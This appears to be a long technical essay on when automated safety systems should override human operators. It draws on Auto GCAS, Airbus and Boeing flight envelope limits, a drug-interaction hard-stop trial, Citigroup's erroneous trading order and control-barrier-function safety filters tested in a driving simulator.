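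The strength of the recovery matters as well as its timing. Lyons and colleagues found that pilots wanted it to be "aggressive and timely". Altunkaya and Özkol define this mathematically. At least one control must stay at its maximum permitted setting until the aircraft is closest to the ground, when it must just touch the safety buffer without entering it. A gentle recovery does not meet this definition, even if it feels more considerate. At 2.5 g, the example aircraft would lose about 364 metres and have to start pulling up 3.6 seconds before impact, well before an alert pilot would see any need.

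The budget also has to cover the safety buffer and any errors in navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot. In the example, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 150 metres of height. If the buffer and errors add up to more than that, no moment of intervention is both safe and acceptable to pilots.

Waiting also improves the evidence. Suppose the pilot has blacked out in one of every 10,000 dives at the ground. A system that intervened 4 seconds before the last possible recovery would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. By the time only 1.5 seconds remain, almost all the alert pilots have pulled up. If one hasn't, the system intervenes for that pilot and the unconscious one, so half of its interventions are needed. This matters for the cost threshold because a pilot who still hasn't reacted is much less likely to recover unaided.

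One reason for caution about the 1.5-second figure is that the test pilots who set it knew exactly which ground they were flying at. Lyons and colleagues note that pilots leave a larger margin in turbulence, in poor visibility or when the aircraft's attitude is changing quickly. In those conditions an alert pilot would probably pull up earlier than in the tests, so the F-16's setting should still avoid most unneeded recoveries. Lyons and colleagues also argue that the same timing rule suits every aircraft, because the requirement for a full-strength recovery already accounts for differences in performance. That is plausible as physics, but a private pilot in a small propeller aircraft may have a very different comfort limit from a test pilot in a fighter.

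Auto GCAS has a good service record on the F-16. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. According to the FAA VAIL Project, F-16s with Auto GCAS had gone more than eight years without such an accident. NASA credits the system with saving 11 F-16 pilots. These figures come from organisations that helped develop the technology, but a fatal crash is hard to overlook. The figures are much better evidence that the system prevents crashes than that it rarely interferes. Pilots' trust in the system supports the second claim only indirectly.

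Simulated dives have the same limitation. Altunkaya and Özkol tested their own design for an F-16 in 850 random dives, and it avoided the ground in 849. Every run began with the aircraft already diving, so the result gives little idea of how often the design would interfere with a routine flight. To measure that, researchers have to run the software on flights where no intervention was needed.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

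NASA adapted the military technology for small civilian aircraft, and the FAA sponsored an independent evaluation at the University of Tulsa. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) tested the technology on the Cessna 172, a popular four-seat propeller aircraft. The study used simulation to measure how well the system protected the aircraft, and data from real flights to measure its unneeded interventions.

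A Cessna can't climb away from a mountain as a fighter can, but it flies slowly enough to turn in a small space. The software therefore predicts three escape paths, a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. It waits until the last usable path is about to become unsafe, then flies it. This gives the pilot as much time as possible but leaves the aircraft no alternative if the prediction is wrong.

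For the protection test, an autopilot flew the simulated aircraft towards the ground in 64,493 different situations over southern California, with varying speeds, bank angles and winds. The system intervened in 49,804 of them, and the aircraft crashed in 771 of those. The headline protection rate of 98.5% is the share of interventions that succeeded. Hook and colleagues found no valid case in which the system failed to act before a crash, having discarded one in which the aircraft started too close to the terrain. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed in very mountainous country, where the aircraft had little ability to climb or turn away.

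For the other test, they used position signals that Cessna 172s had broadcast around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. They reconstructed details such as bank angle, then ran the software on the recorded flights to see when it would have taken control. It would have done so at least once in 34% of the 8,241 flight segments, and 6,757 times in 3,377 hours of flying, or about once every half hour. None of these flights ended in a collision with the ground.

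| | Simulated dives | Recorded flights |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 64,493 | 8,241 |
| Activations | 49,804 | 6,757 |
| Main result | 98.5% of activations prevented a crash | 34% of flights had at least one activation |

Most of the activations on real flights were near airports. A pilot who is landing flies low and slowly towards the ground intentionally, but pilots also fly this way shortly before some crashes. On an F-16, the landing gear can help show whether the pilot intends to land, and the developers counted only crashes with the gear up as ones that Auto GCAS should prevent. The wheels of a Cessna 172 are normally fixed in place, so their position doesn't show whether the pilot intends to land.

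The light-aircraft system instead uses a map of rectangular zones around known runways and doesn't intervene inside them. Hook and colleagues found that, for flights from March 2021, the zones raised the share of flights with no activations from 40% to 66% and reduced total activations from 3,482 to 1,819.

Many of the remaining activations happened just outside a zone, especially when pilots practised touch-and-goes, repeatedly landing, taking off again without stopping and circling back. Satellite positioning errors sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was actually on it. Hook and colleagues warn that an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing could itself endanger the aircraft, so a nuisance activation there could also breach the requirement to do no harm.

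One suggestion is to suppress interventions within a set distance of an airstrip instead of inside a strict rectangle. That would remove many unneeded activations, but it would also leave more of the approach and climb unprotected, and pilots can hit the ground there too. The developers would need to compare the activations they removed with the crashes the system could no longer prevent.

The 34% figure includes several activations on one training flight that Hook and colleagues judged to be warranted, because the pilot was practising emergency landings away from a runway. Fewer than 1% of the flights they processed had false altitude readings, such as a sudden drop to almost zero. The flight reconstructions also left out the wind. Correcting for all of this probably wouldn't bring the rate down to something pilots would accept, but the exact percentage depends on the data and on how many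 of the flights involved training.

Hook and colleagues describe a trade-off between protection and nuisance, and place this system towards the high end of both. Their simulations suggest that some of the nuisance may be avoidable with little loss of protection. The software was meant to intervene when the escape path came within 50 feet of the terrain, yet most recoveries cleared the ground by more than that. The system therefore acts earlier than it needs to, at least over easy terrain, and a more accurate prediction would let it wait longer. Reducing the 50-foot buffer instead would be riskier, because it would also reduce the margin in the mountains, where most of the crashes occurred.

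### When real danger is rare

Auto GCAS can wait for alert pilots to pull up, which shows that they don't need it to intervene. A car that checks whether its driver is drunk before it will move can't wait in this way, because a sober driver who has just sat down does nothing to show that they are sober. The car has to rely on the accuracy of its test, and almost everyone it tests is sober.

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress from the US road safety regulator, gives an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year by Americans. A separate estimate puts alcohol-impaired driving episodes at 127 million, or about one for every 1,800 trips.

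Suppose every car has a detector that is 99.9% accurate in both directions. It wrongly blocks one sober trip in a thousand and misses one impaired trip in a thousand.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sober trips | 227 million | 226.6 billion |
| Impaired trips | 126.9 million | 127,000 |

The detector stops nearly every impaired trip, but only 36% of its about 354 million blocks a year are correct. The mistaken blocks amount to roughly one a year for every licensed driver in the country.

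For half the blocks to be right, the detector could wrongly block only about one sober trip in 1,800. For nine in ten to be right, it could wrongly block only about one in 16,000. Nearly all the improvement has to come from blocking fewer sober trips, because the detector in the example already catches almost all drunk drivers.

The calculation assumes that every trip is made in a car with a detector, that the car tests the driver once per trip, and that each episode of impaired driving is one trip. It also combines trip figures for 2022 with impairment figures for 2020. The most doubtful assumption is that the error rate is the same for everyone. A detector that measures alcohol is much more likely to misjudge a driver just below the legal limit than one who has had nothing to drink, so the number of trips wrongly blocked would depend heavily on how many drivers are near the limit.

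NHTSA's own estimate is lower. The agency says 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both wrong blocks and missed drunk drivers, but it doesn't explain its assumptions. At one error per thousand tests, ten million errors would require ten billion tests, or about 4% of all trips. The estimate could fit a period when few cars had the technology, or a detector that seldom blocks people who haven't been drinking. The problem is serious on either estimate, and NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come anywhere close to 99.9% accuracy.

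Unlike a diving aircraft, a parked car allows time to test again. If the car blocked a trip only after two positive results, and the errors in the two tests were independent, wrong blocks would fall from 227 million to about 227,000. Missed impaired trips would double to about 254,000, and more than 99% of blocks would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If something about a driver's breath or face causes a false result, it will probably still be there a minute later, so a useful second test would have to measure something different.

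Once the car is moving, the software can gather more evidence, for example from how the driver steers, but the options for acting on it get worse. In NHTSA's view, preventing or limiting movement would likely work before a trip starts, whereas stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

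## Choosing between warnings, resistance, soft limits and hard limits

Inagaki and Sheridan considered three responses to an unsafe lane change: warning the driver, stiffening the steering wheel, and preventing the wheel from turning the car. All three can start at the same moment and use the same evidence, but they leave the driver different amounts of control, which can help or harm.

### From a chime to a locked wheel

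| Response | What the operator can still do | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Anything | A false warning does little direct harm | The operator may miss it or ignore it |
| Resistance | Anything, with more effort | The operator feels it at once, in the control they are using | The operator may not know what the force means |
| Soft limit | Go past the limit by a deliberate extra action | It catches slips and still allows exceptions | The extra action can become a habit |
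| Hard limit | Nothing beyond the limit, while the system works | It works on an operator who is confused, rushed or unconscious | It blocks the rare command that was right |

The difference between resistance and a soft limit is one of degree. A steering wheel or accelerator pedal that gradually gets harder to move provides resistance. If it suddenly gets much harder to move at a definite point, that point is a soft limit.

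The choice between a soft and a hard limit depends largely on what operators do when they reach the soft one. As before, *M* is the cost of the harm and *F* the cost of an unneeded intervention, but *p* is now the probability that a command reaching the limit is dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that the operator pushes a dangerous command past the soft limit, and *s* the chance that they push a safe one past it. Then

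expected cost of a soft limit = *pqM* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*F*

expected cost of a hard limit = (1 − *p*)*F*

and the hard limit is cheaper when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *sF* / (*qM*)

Suppose *M* is 1,000, *F* is 100 and operators push through 90% of safe commands. If they also push through 90% of dangerous ones, the hard limit is better when more than about 9% of the commands that reach it are dangerous. If they push through only 5% of dangerous ones, that threshold rises to 64%. A soft limit is therefore worth little unless operators can tell safe commands from dangerous ones.

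The calculation assumes that the extra action takes no time or effort, which is roughly true of pushing harder on a pedal but not of finding a colleague to approve an order. It also requires separate values for *q* and *s*. A log of how often operators passed a limit combines the two, so to separate them someone has to check afterwards which of those commands were justified.

### Airbus and Boeing

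Airbus and Boeing have built their different views on hard limits into their fly-by-wire controls. In an Airbus, the computers respond to the pilot's sidestick according to a "control law". *Normal law* applies when the computers, sensors and hydraulics are in good order. On the A320, it keeps four quantities within fixed limits:

| Quantity | Limit on the A320 in normal law |
|---|---|
| Pitch, the angle of the nose | 30° up, 15° down |
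| Bank | 67° |
| Load factor, the force of a manoeuvre in multiples of weight | 2.5 g to −1 g with the flaps retracted |
| Angle of attack, between the wing and the oncoming air | A maximum that depends on the flaps and keeps the aircraft from stalling |

These are hard limits. The US regulator, the FAA, wrote extra rules for the newer A350 because its existing ones did not cover such a design. These *Special Conditions* describe a system that stops the pilot from exceeding the load limit "inadvertently or intentionally".

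An A320 pilot reaches a soft limit before the hard one. Past 33° of bank, the pilot has to keep holding the stick over, and the aircraft rolls back to 33° if they let go. Angle of attack works in a similar way, according to *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Above a threshold, the position of the stick directly sets the angle. Pulling the stick gently all the way back produces the maximum allowed angle, and letting go returns the aircraft to the threshold.

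Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have soft limits without hard limits behind them. If a 777 pilot banks beyond about 35°, the control wheel pushes back, and if the pilot releases the wheel, the aircraft returns to about 30°. Near the stall, the control column becomes much heavier to pull. The pilot can still get the extra bank or pitch by using more force.

Airbus's case is strongest when the pilot needs the aircraft's maximum performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull fully back at once and let the computers find the edge of the stall. On a Boeing, the pilot has to find that edge by feel during the emergency. Boeing's case rests on the structural margin beyond the limit load. Regulations require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times that load without breaking, so a pilot who can pull more than 2.5 g has some strength in reserve. In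 Billings's incident reports, crews used that reserve and bent their aircraft but landed them. Angle of attack has no such reserve, because the wing produces less lift beyond the stall and a pilot trying to climb gains nothing by going past it.

This suggests that the two manufacturers needn't give the same answer for all four quantities. A hard limit on angle of attack has very little downside for the pilot, while one on load factor or bank could, very occasionally, stop a pilot from avoiding a collision. In later rules, the FAA acknowledges that protection functions can restrict manoeuvring and requires that they not interfere with the manoeuvres pilots need in an emergency.

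Either kind of protection can also be absent when the pilot expects it. Airbus's limits are hard only in normal law. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic and switched to another control law, which had no stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The 777's low-speed protections include an autothrottle that can add power by itself, but not in every mode. After a 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, the NTSB recommended that Boeing's training material explain and demonstrate when the autothrottle won't add power by itself.

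### A hard limit over the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, flew into a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain ditched in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

The hard limit on angle of attack was available because the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity, soon after the bird strike. Starting it was the eleventh step on the checklist, and the crew ran out of time after the ninth. The NTSB found that without that power, the aircraft would not have stayed in normal law.

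The captain then flew more slowly than he intended, and for the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed recommended for its configuration. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it. Fifteen of these alerts sounded between 300 feet and the water, and the low-speed warning never did. The NTSB thought the captain was too overloaded to keep watching the airspeed display. Other alerts blocked the spoken warning and he could easily overlook the visual one, but the hard limit needed none of his attention.

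In the last 50 feet, the pilot pulled the stick back to its stop to raise the nose and soften the landing. The protection let him do this without any risk of a stall. But although he was commanding the maximum angle of attack, 17.5°, the aircraft touched down at only 13° to 14°, still descending at 12.5 feet per second.

*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the accident investigation's performance study. The protection mode included a damping term to suppress the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades speed for height. Near the water, that term reduced the effect of the captain's pull on the stick, and the nose rose from 9.5° to 11° and then sank back. One pilot on the forum asked why the damping should act just before touchdown, when no oscillation has time to develop. A hard limit is justified for preventing a stall, but not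 for smoothing the aircraft's motion in the last two seconds before impact.

It is unclear how much difference this made. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page of lessons from the accident, states that the protection "inhibited the flare", meaning the final raising of the nose. But the NTSB concluded that the aircraft gave the most performance possible for its weight and configuration at that moment, which seems inconsistent with its own figure of 3.5° to spare. It attributed the hard landing mainly to low airspeed, and its simulator tests support this. Pilots who knew what was coming tried to reach the water on a path only half a degree below horizontal. In 11 of 12 usable runs, they came down at 1.5° to 3.6°, a range that includes the real flight's 3.4°. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who arrived fast and levelled off just above the surface.

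The captain also had no way of knowing that the aircraft might respond less than he commanded. Airbus's training did not cover this, and the NTSB recommended adding it. A pilot who knows that the aircraft can respond less to the controls in slow flight has another reason to keep the speed up.

### Steering towards an occupied lane

Engineers can test the choice more directly in a driving simulator. Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, compared the same three responses when another vehicle is in the driver's blind spot. They called the heavier wheel "soft protection". Their "hard protection" cancelled the driver's steering and controlled the angle of the tyres.

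In their later experiment on the same three designs, hard protection prevented collisions more effectively than the other two, and soft protection was barely better than the warning. This is disappointing because resistance could have combined most of the safety of a hard limit with most of the freedom of a warning.

One likely explanation is that the driver still has to work out what is wrong when the wheel gets heavy. A driver who has checked the mirror and believes the lane is clear has no obvious reason to connect the extra weight with a car they can't see, and may just turn harder. In the formula, *q* is then high. Resistance might work better against a slip, such as drifting out of the lane while looking at a phone, because the driver doesn't mean to leave the lane.

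Counting only collisions also favours hard protection, because it leaves out the harm from wrong interventions and drivers' reluctance to accept such protection. Inagaki and Sheridan had discussed both.

Experience may change how drivers respond. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh treated drivers' understanding of what a system can do as part of the design problem. They compared a steering wheel with variable friction to another form of assistance during critical lane changes. In a longer simulator experiment, 42 drivers used a system that adapted to the situation as they faced dangerous lane changes in four stages over a month. Collisions fell significantly the first time they drove with it. Designers can therefore learn from a single session whether a limit prevents crashes, but they need longer trials to learn whether drivers come to understand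 it.

### A prescription that needed a phone call

Doctors dismiss most of the pop-up warnings in hospital prescribing software, which makes a firmer barrier tempting. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested one in a randomised trial at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007.

The trial concerned two drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two groups. In one group, clinicians who ordered the second drug met a "nearly hard stop" and had to call the pharmacy to continue, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The other group kept the existing practice, in which the pharmacist called the clinician, according to the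 medical blogger doctorrw (2010) in *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams*, so the main difference was who had to make the call before the order could go ahead.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Shifting that burden to the prescriber made the desired response about four times as common. But the university's review board, which protects patients in research, ended the trial early because four patients in the first group had waited for a drug they needed. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health column, reports that some waited up to three days because the prescriber became distracted.

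Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four was harmed. Strom said that the stop "actually hurt people", according to FierceHealthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. He may have meant only that patients went without treatment, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

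At the usual rate of 13.5%, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders without the stop, so it prevented roughly 85 more, or 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether the board made the right decision depends partly on how many of those 85 patients would have bled. If the answer were one in 50, the stop would have prevented about two serious bleeds and caused four delays. The trial doesn't show the real number because it measured what clinicians ordered, not how patients fared. It also counted any dropped order as a success, although a few patients need both drugs and can take them under close monitoring.

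This was nominally a soft limit because a clinician could override it with a phone call, but it worked as a hard limit when a busy doctor put off the call and then forgot. Designers should therefore measure how long the extra action takes under realistic conditions and find out what happens to the patient if nobody completes it.

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate, usually have both soft and hard limits. The hospital loads the pump with a library of drugs and doses. A nurse who enters a dose above the soft limit must confirm it before the pump will start. If the dose is above the hard limit, the pump won't start until the nurse enters a lower one. Two limits suit dosing better than one because a very ill patient may need an unusually large dose, but a misplaced decimal point can multiply a dose by ten, and for many drugs no patient should receive that much.

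Many pumps also let a nurse run an infusion outside the library, where neither limit applies. Nurses need this option for drugs that the library doesn't contain, but a hospital that tightens its hard limits too far may push them towards using it more often. The pump's records show how often nurses confirm a dose above the soft limit, but a high rate could mean either that they have stopped reading the alerts or that the pharmacists set the limit too low for the ward's patients. To find out which, a pharmacist has to compare the confirmed doses with what those patients needed.

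### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a typing error at Citigroup's London trading business got past enough of the firm's warnings, soft limits and hard limits to move European share prices. Two UK regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Their accounts, published in May 2024, are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

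A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an external price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

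A pop-up then appeared with 711 messages, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 reported hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, and dismissed them. A soft limit of $100 million on the value of the whole basket might have revealed the mistake, but it also depended on the missing price data. Its message, at the bottom of the list, reported only that the software could not find the value.

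| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| The trader's intention | $58 million |
| The order as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Stopped on entry to the trading algorithm | $7 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was selling | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 of the 349 orders and let the other 291 through. A second pop-up then showed the correct total for what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An algorithm began selling in small portions over the day, so little of the order had reached the market when the trader noticed something wrong in a separate risk system and cancelled it at 09:10, about 14 minutes after it went in. By then one index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup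 had sold 24 times what the trader intended and lost $48 million.

The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one, set at $4 billion, since 2013, and the firm added the same limit in London 11 days after the error. It also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

The trader clicked through 711 messages, a habit traders had learned from the pop-up. After a smaller error on the same desk in November 2020, the trader involved said the warnings often appeared because of problems with market data. In August 2020, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders in the region were right to dismiss soft limits. Because *q* was close to one and nobody measured it, the soft limits did little for the firm beyond recording that it had warned its traders.

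Hard controls could also become looser over time. One control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. The firm raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and did not review it until after the incident more than two years later. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

### When a hard limit is justified

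The case for a hard limit is clearest when the largest command anyone could sensibly give is far smaller than the smallest one that would be disastrous. Citigroup's $4 billion limit is almost 70 times the trade its trader meant to make and less than a hundredth of the one entered. A limit in that gap almost never blocks a legitimate command, so *F* hardly matters and the limit doesn't need to be precise. For many drugs, there is a similar gap between a sensible dose and a tenfold overdose. A hard limit on stalling is justified for a different reason, which is that a pilot gains nothing by going past the stall.

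The two drugs in the Philadelphia trial had no such gap. The software couldn't distinguish a dangerous order from a necessary one, because the difference lay in the patient's condition. Lane changes pose a similar problem when the driver has seen something the sensors haven't detected. In these cases, a stronger barrier blocks more good commands along with the bad ones, and better information would help more. If a designer still wants a firm stop, someone has to be available to lift it quickly. In a hospital, this could be a pharmacist who receives the blocked order immediately and calls the doctor, so that treatment doesn't depend on the doctor remembering.

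A soft limit that works poorly is a reason to consider a hard one, but only after trying to improve the soft one. Citigroup, for example, could have shown its trader the basket's total size on a single line and required the trader to retype it. The steering experiments are stronger evidence for a hard limit, because drivers received one clear signal at the right moment and the heavier wheel still achieved little more than a sound did.

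If there is room for both, a designer can put a soft limit at the edge of ordinary use and a hard limit well beyond it, as Airbus does with bank angle and hospitals do with pump doses. Operators can then handle the unusual cases in between. The hard limit has to apply to the quantity that causes the damage, which for Citigroup was the whole basket rather than each stock, and it should still work when a data feed fails. It should also let the operator use the full range up to the limit. In the Hudson landing, the automation kept the captain from using the last 3.5° of angle of attack, which he could have used without stalling.

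## Computing the smallest correction to the operator's input

An infusion pump can use a fixed limit because a tenfold overdose is always dangerous. A fixed limit wouldn't work for an accelerator pedal, since full throttle is harmless on an empty straight but dangerous just before a hairpin bend. A safety filter instead checks each command against the current situation and alters only those that would lead to an unsafe state.

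### Safe states and the remaining margin

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state is everything that determines what the vehicle can do next, such as its position and speed. The constraint set contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong so far. The safe set contains only those states in the constraint set from which the controls can keep the vehicle within that set indefinitely. A command that breaks no rule now can make a later disaster unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

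A filter also needs a number for how much room is left. For a car heading straight at a stationary obstacle, the number can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop:

margin = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*)

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *b* the car's maximum braking deceleration. At a margin of zero, full braking stops the car just as it reaches the obstacle. Below zero, braking alone can't prevent the collision.

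The margin is only as accurate as the values used to calculate it. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If rain halves its grip, it needs 50 metres, and a filter that still assumes a dry road overestimates the margin by 25 metres.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is an older way of using a safe set. A primary controller, which can be a human or software too complex to verify fully, normally operates the system. A monitor tracks the system's state, and a simple backup controller always has a safe response ready. If the primary controller's command would take the system out of the safe set, a switch gives control to the backup. This layout is known as the Simplex architecture.

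Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. In Auto GCAS, for example, the pilot is the primary controller and the roll and pull-up maneuver is the backup.

For a simple system, engineers can calculate the safe set in advance. For a complicated one, the software can predict the backup manoeuvre during operation, as Auto GCAS does, and check that it ends somewhere the vehicle can stay, such as at rest for a car or circling for an aircraft. This copes better with changing surroundings, but predictions become less accurate further into the future. The software doesn't have to find a new escape path every time, because the vehicle can follow the last one that passed the check. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares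 three recent versions of the idea by the situations in which each leaves the command alone.

A car that can intervene only by switching to a backup controller that brakes as hard as possible is unpleasant to ride in. Near the edge of the safe set, control may also switch rapidly between the operator and the backup, which wears out the machinery. Designers can reduce this rapid switching by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, or they can replace the switch with a rule that corrects the operator's command gradually.

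### Two rules for changing a command

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compares a rule of each kind. The last-resort filter passes on the human's command unchanged while the margin is above zero, and at zero replaces it with the safest command available. Auto GCAS works in much the same way.

A minimal-deviation filter looks for the command closest to the human's that doesn't use up the margin too quickly. At each time step, it chooses *u* to

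minimise ‖*u_human* − *u*‖² subject to *Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *γV*(*x*)

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the current state.
- *u_human* is the human's command, and *u* is the command that reaches the machinery. Each can combine several controls, such as steering, throttle and brake.
- ‖*u_human* − *u*‖² is the squared size of the change, added up over all the controls.
- *V*(*x*) is the margin now, assuming the safest possible commands from here on.
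- *Q*(*x*, *u*) is the margin if the machine applies *u* for one step and the safest commands after that.
- *γ* (gamma) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It sets the share of the margin that has to remain after each step.

A function that can serve as *V* in such a rule is called a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic theory and describes uses in cars and in robots that walk across stepping stones.

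If the margin *V* is zero or more, at least one command satisfies the rule, because the safest command keeps the margin at *V*, which is at least *γV*. Whichever of the qualifying commands the filter picks, the next margin is also at least zero, so the same argument applies at the next step. The system therefore stays safe forever, provided that *V* and *Q* are correct.

### Braking from 20 metres per second

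Suppose a driver is coasting at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, in a car that can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. The filter works in steps of 0.1 seconds with *γ* = 0.9. Ignoring drag, the car covers 2 metres in each step.

At 50 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 50 − 25 = 25 metres. Coasting for one step leaves 23 metres, and the rule requires at least 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so the driver may coast. At 35 metres, the margin is 10 metres and the rule requires 9, but coasting would leave only 8. The filter therefore brakes at about 4 metres per second squared, the gentlest braking that leaves 9 metres.

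| Distance to obstacle | Margin | Last-resort filter | Minimal-deviation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 m | No braking | No braking |
| 45 m | 20 m | No braking | No braking |
| 40 m | 15 m | No braking | 2 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | No braking | 4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | No braking | 6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

Each row assumes that the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second when it reaches that distance. With the minimal-deviation filter working, the car would already have slowed down. If the driver kept coasting, the braking would build up to just under 7 metres per second squared and never reach the maximum.

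The smoother stop requires the filter to start braking at 45 metres, one second before the last-resort filter would. A driver who meant to wait until 30 metres and then brake at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in time, with more than a metre to spare, so for that driver the early braking is unneeded. It is also mild, which lowers the penalty *F* for an unneeded intervention. In the earlier example with a 50% threshold for intervening, reducing *F* from 100 to 10 lowers the threshold to about 9%. Experiments are needed to find out whether drivers prefer many small corrections to a few large ones.

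The choice of *γ* largely determines how early the filter acts. At *γ* = 0, the rule only stops the next margin from falling below zero, and the filter doesn't act until the car is 27 metres away. At *γ* = 0.99, it would start braking from 225 metres. The length of the time step also matters. Keeping 90% of the margin every hundredth of a second would let it fall to about 35% in a tenth of a second, so keeping 90% every tenth of a second is much stricter.

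The steps can also make a last-resort filter fail if it checks only the current margin. At 26 metres the margin is still positive, so the filter lets the driver coast. One step later the car is at 24 metres, one metre too close to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second despite full braking. A filter can avoid this by calculating where the command would lead before passing it on, or by keeping a small buffer.

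The minimal-deviation rule may have no solution when the margin is already negative, for example because an obstacle is closer than the sensors first indicated. At a margin of −1 metre, the rule requires at least −0.9, but even full braking can only hold it at −1, so no command satisfies the rule. *FAITH* (2026) notes that the rule also doesn't define which command would do the least harm, so the designer has to add that separately. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a fallback for such failures as one of a filter's requirements, along with recent estimates of the system's state and corrections that the machine can carry out.

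### Eighty-three drivers at Silverstone

Oh and colleagues tested both rules in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, with a physical steering wheel and pedals. Participants drove a BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit. The only other car on the track was less powerful, which encouraged them to overtake. The filters had to keep the participant's car on the track and away from the other one.

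No simple formula gives a racing car's margin in a corner, so a neural network learned it from more than three weeks of simulated driving. The car restarted from rest after every failure, and the network could learn little about danger from a stationary car. The training software therefore brought the car up to speed and then often forced it into dangerous situations, for example by holding the throttle fully open. Both filters used the same network.

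The 83 participants were unpaid volunteers from one university. The researchers put 29 in a group with the minimal-deviation filter, 29 in a group with the last-resort filter and 25 in a group with no filter, and balanced the groups by driving experience. The typical participant could drive but had never raced. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under their group's condition, then another five without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups only that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect them equally.

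Both filters showed each correction on the screen as it happened. A horizontal arrow showed the change in steering, and a vertical arrow showed the change in throttle or braking. Longer arrows meant larger changes. The experiment had no version without arrows, so it can't show how much they helped.

The researchers counted how often drivers left the track or hit the other car. They measured agency by the difference between the driver's command and the one the car received, and comfort by jerk, how abruptly acceleration changes. After each session, participants rated their confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction on five-point scales. The table shows how the minimal-deviation group compared with the others in the middle session.

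| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Hitting the other car | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling in control | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
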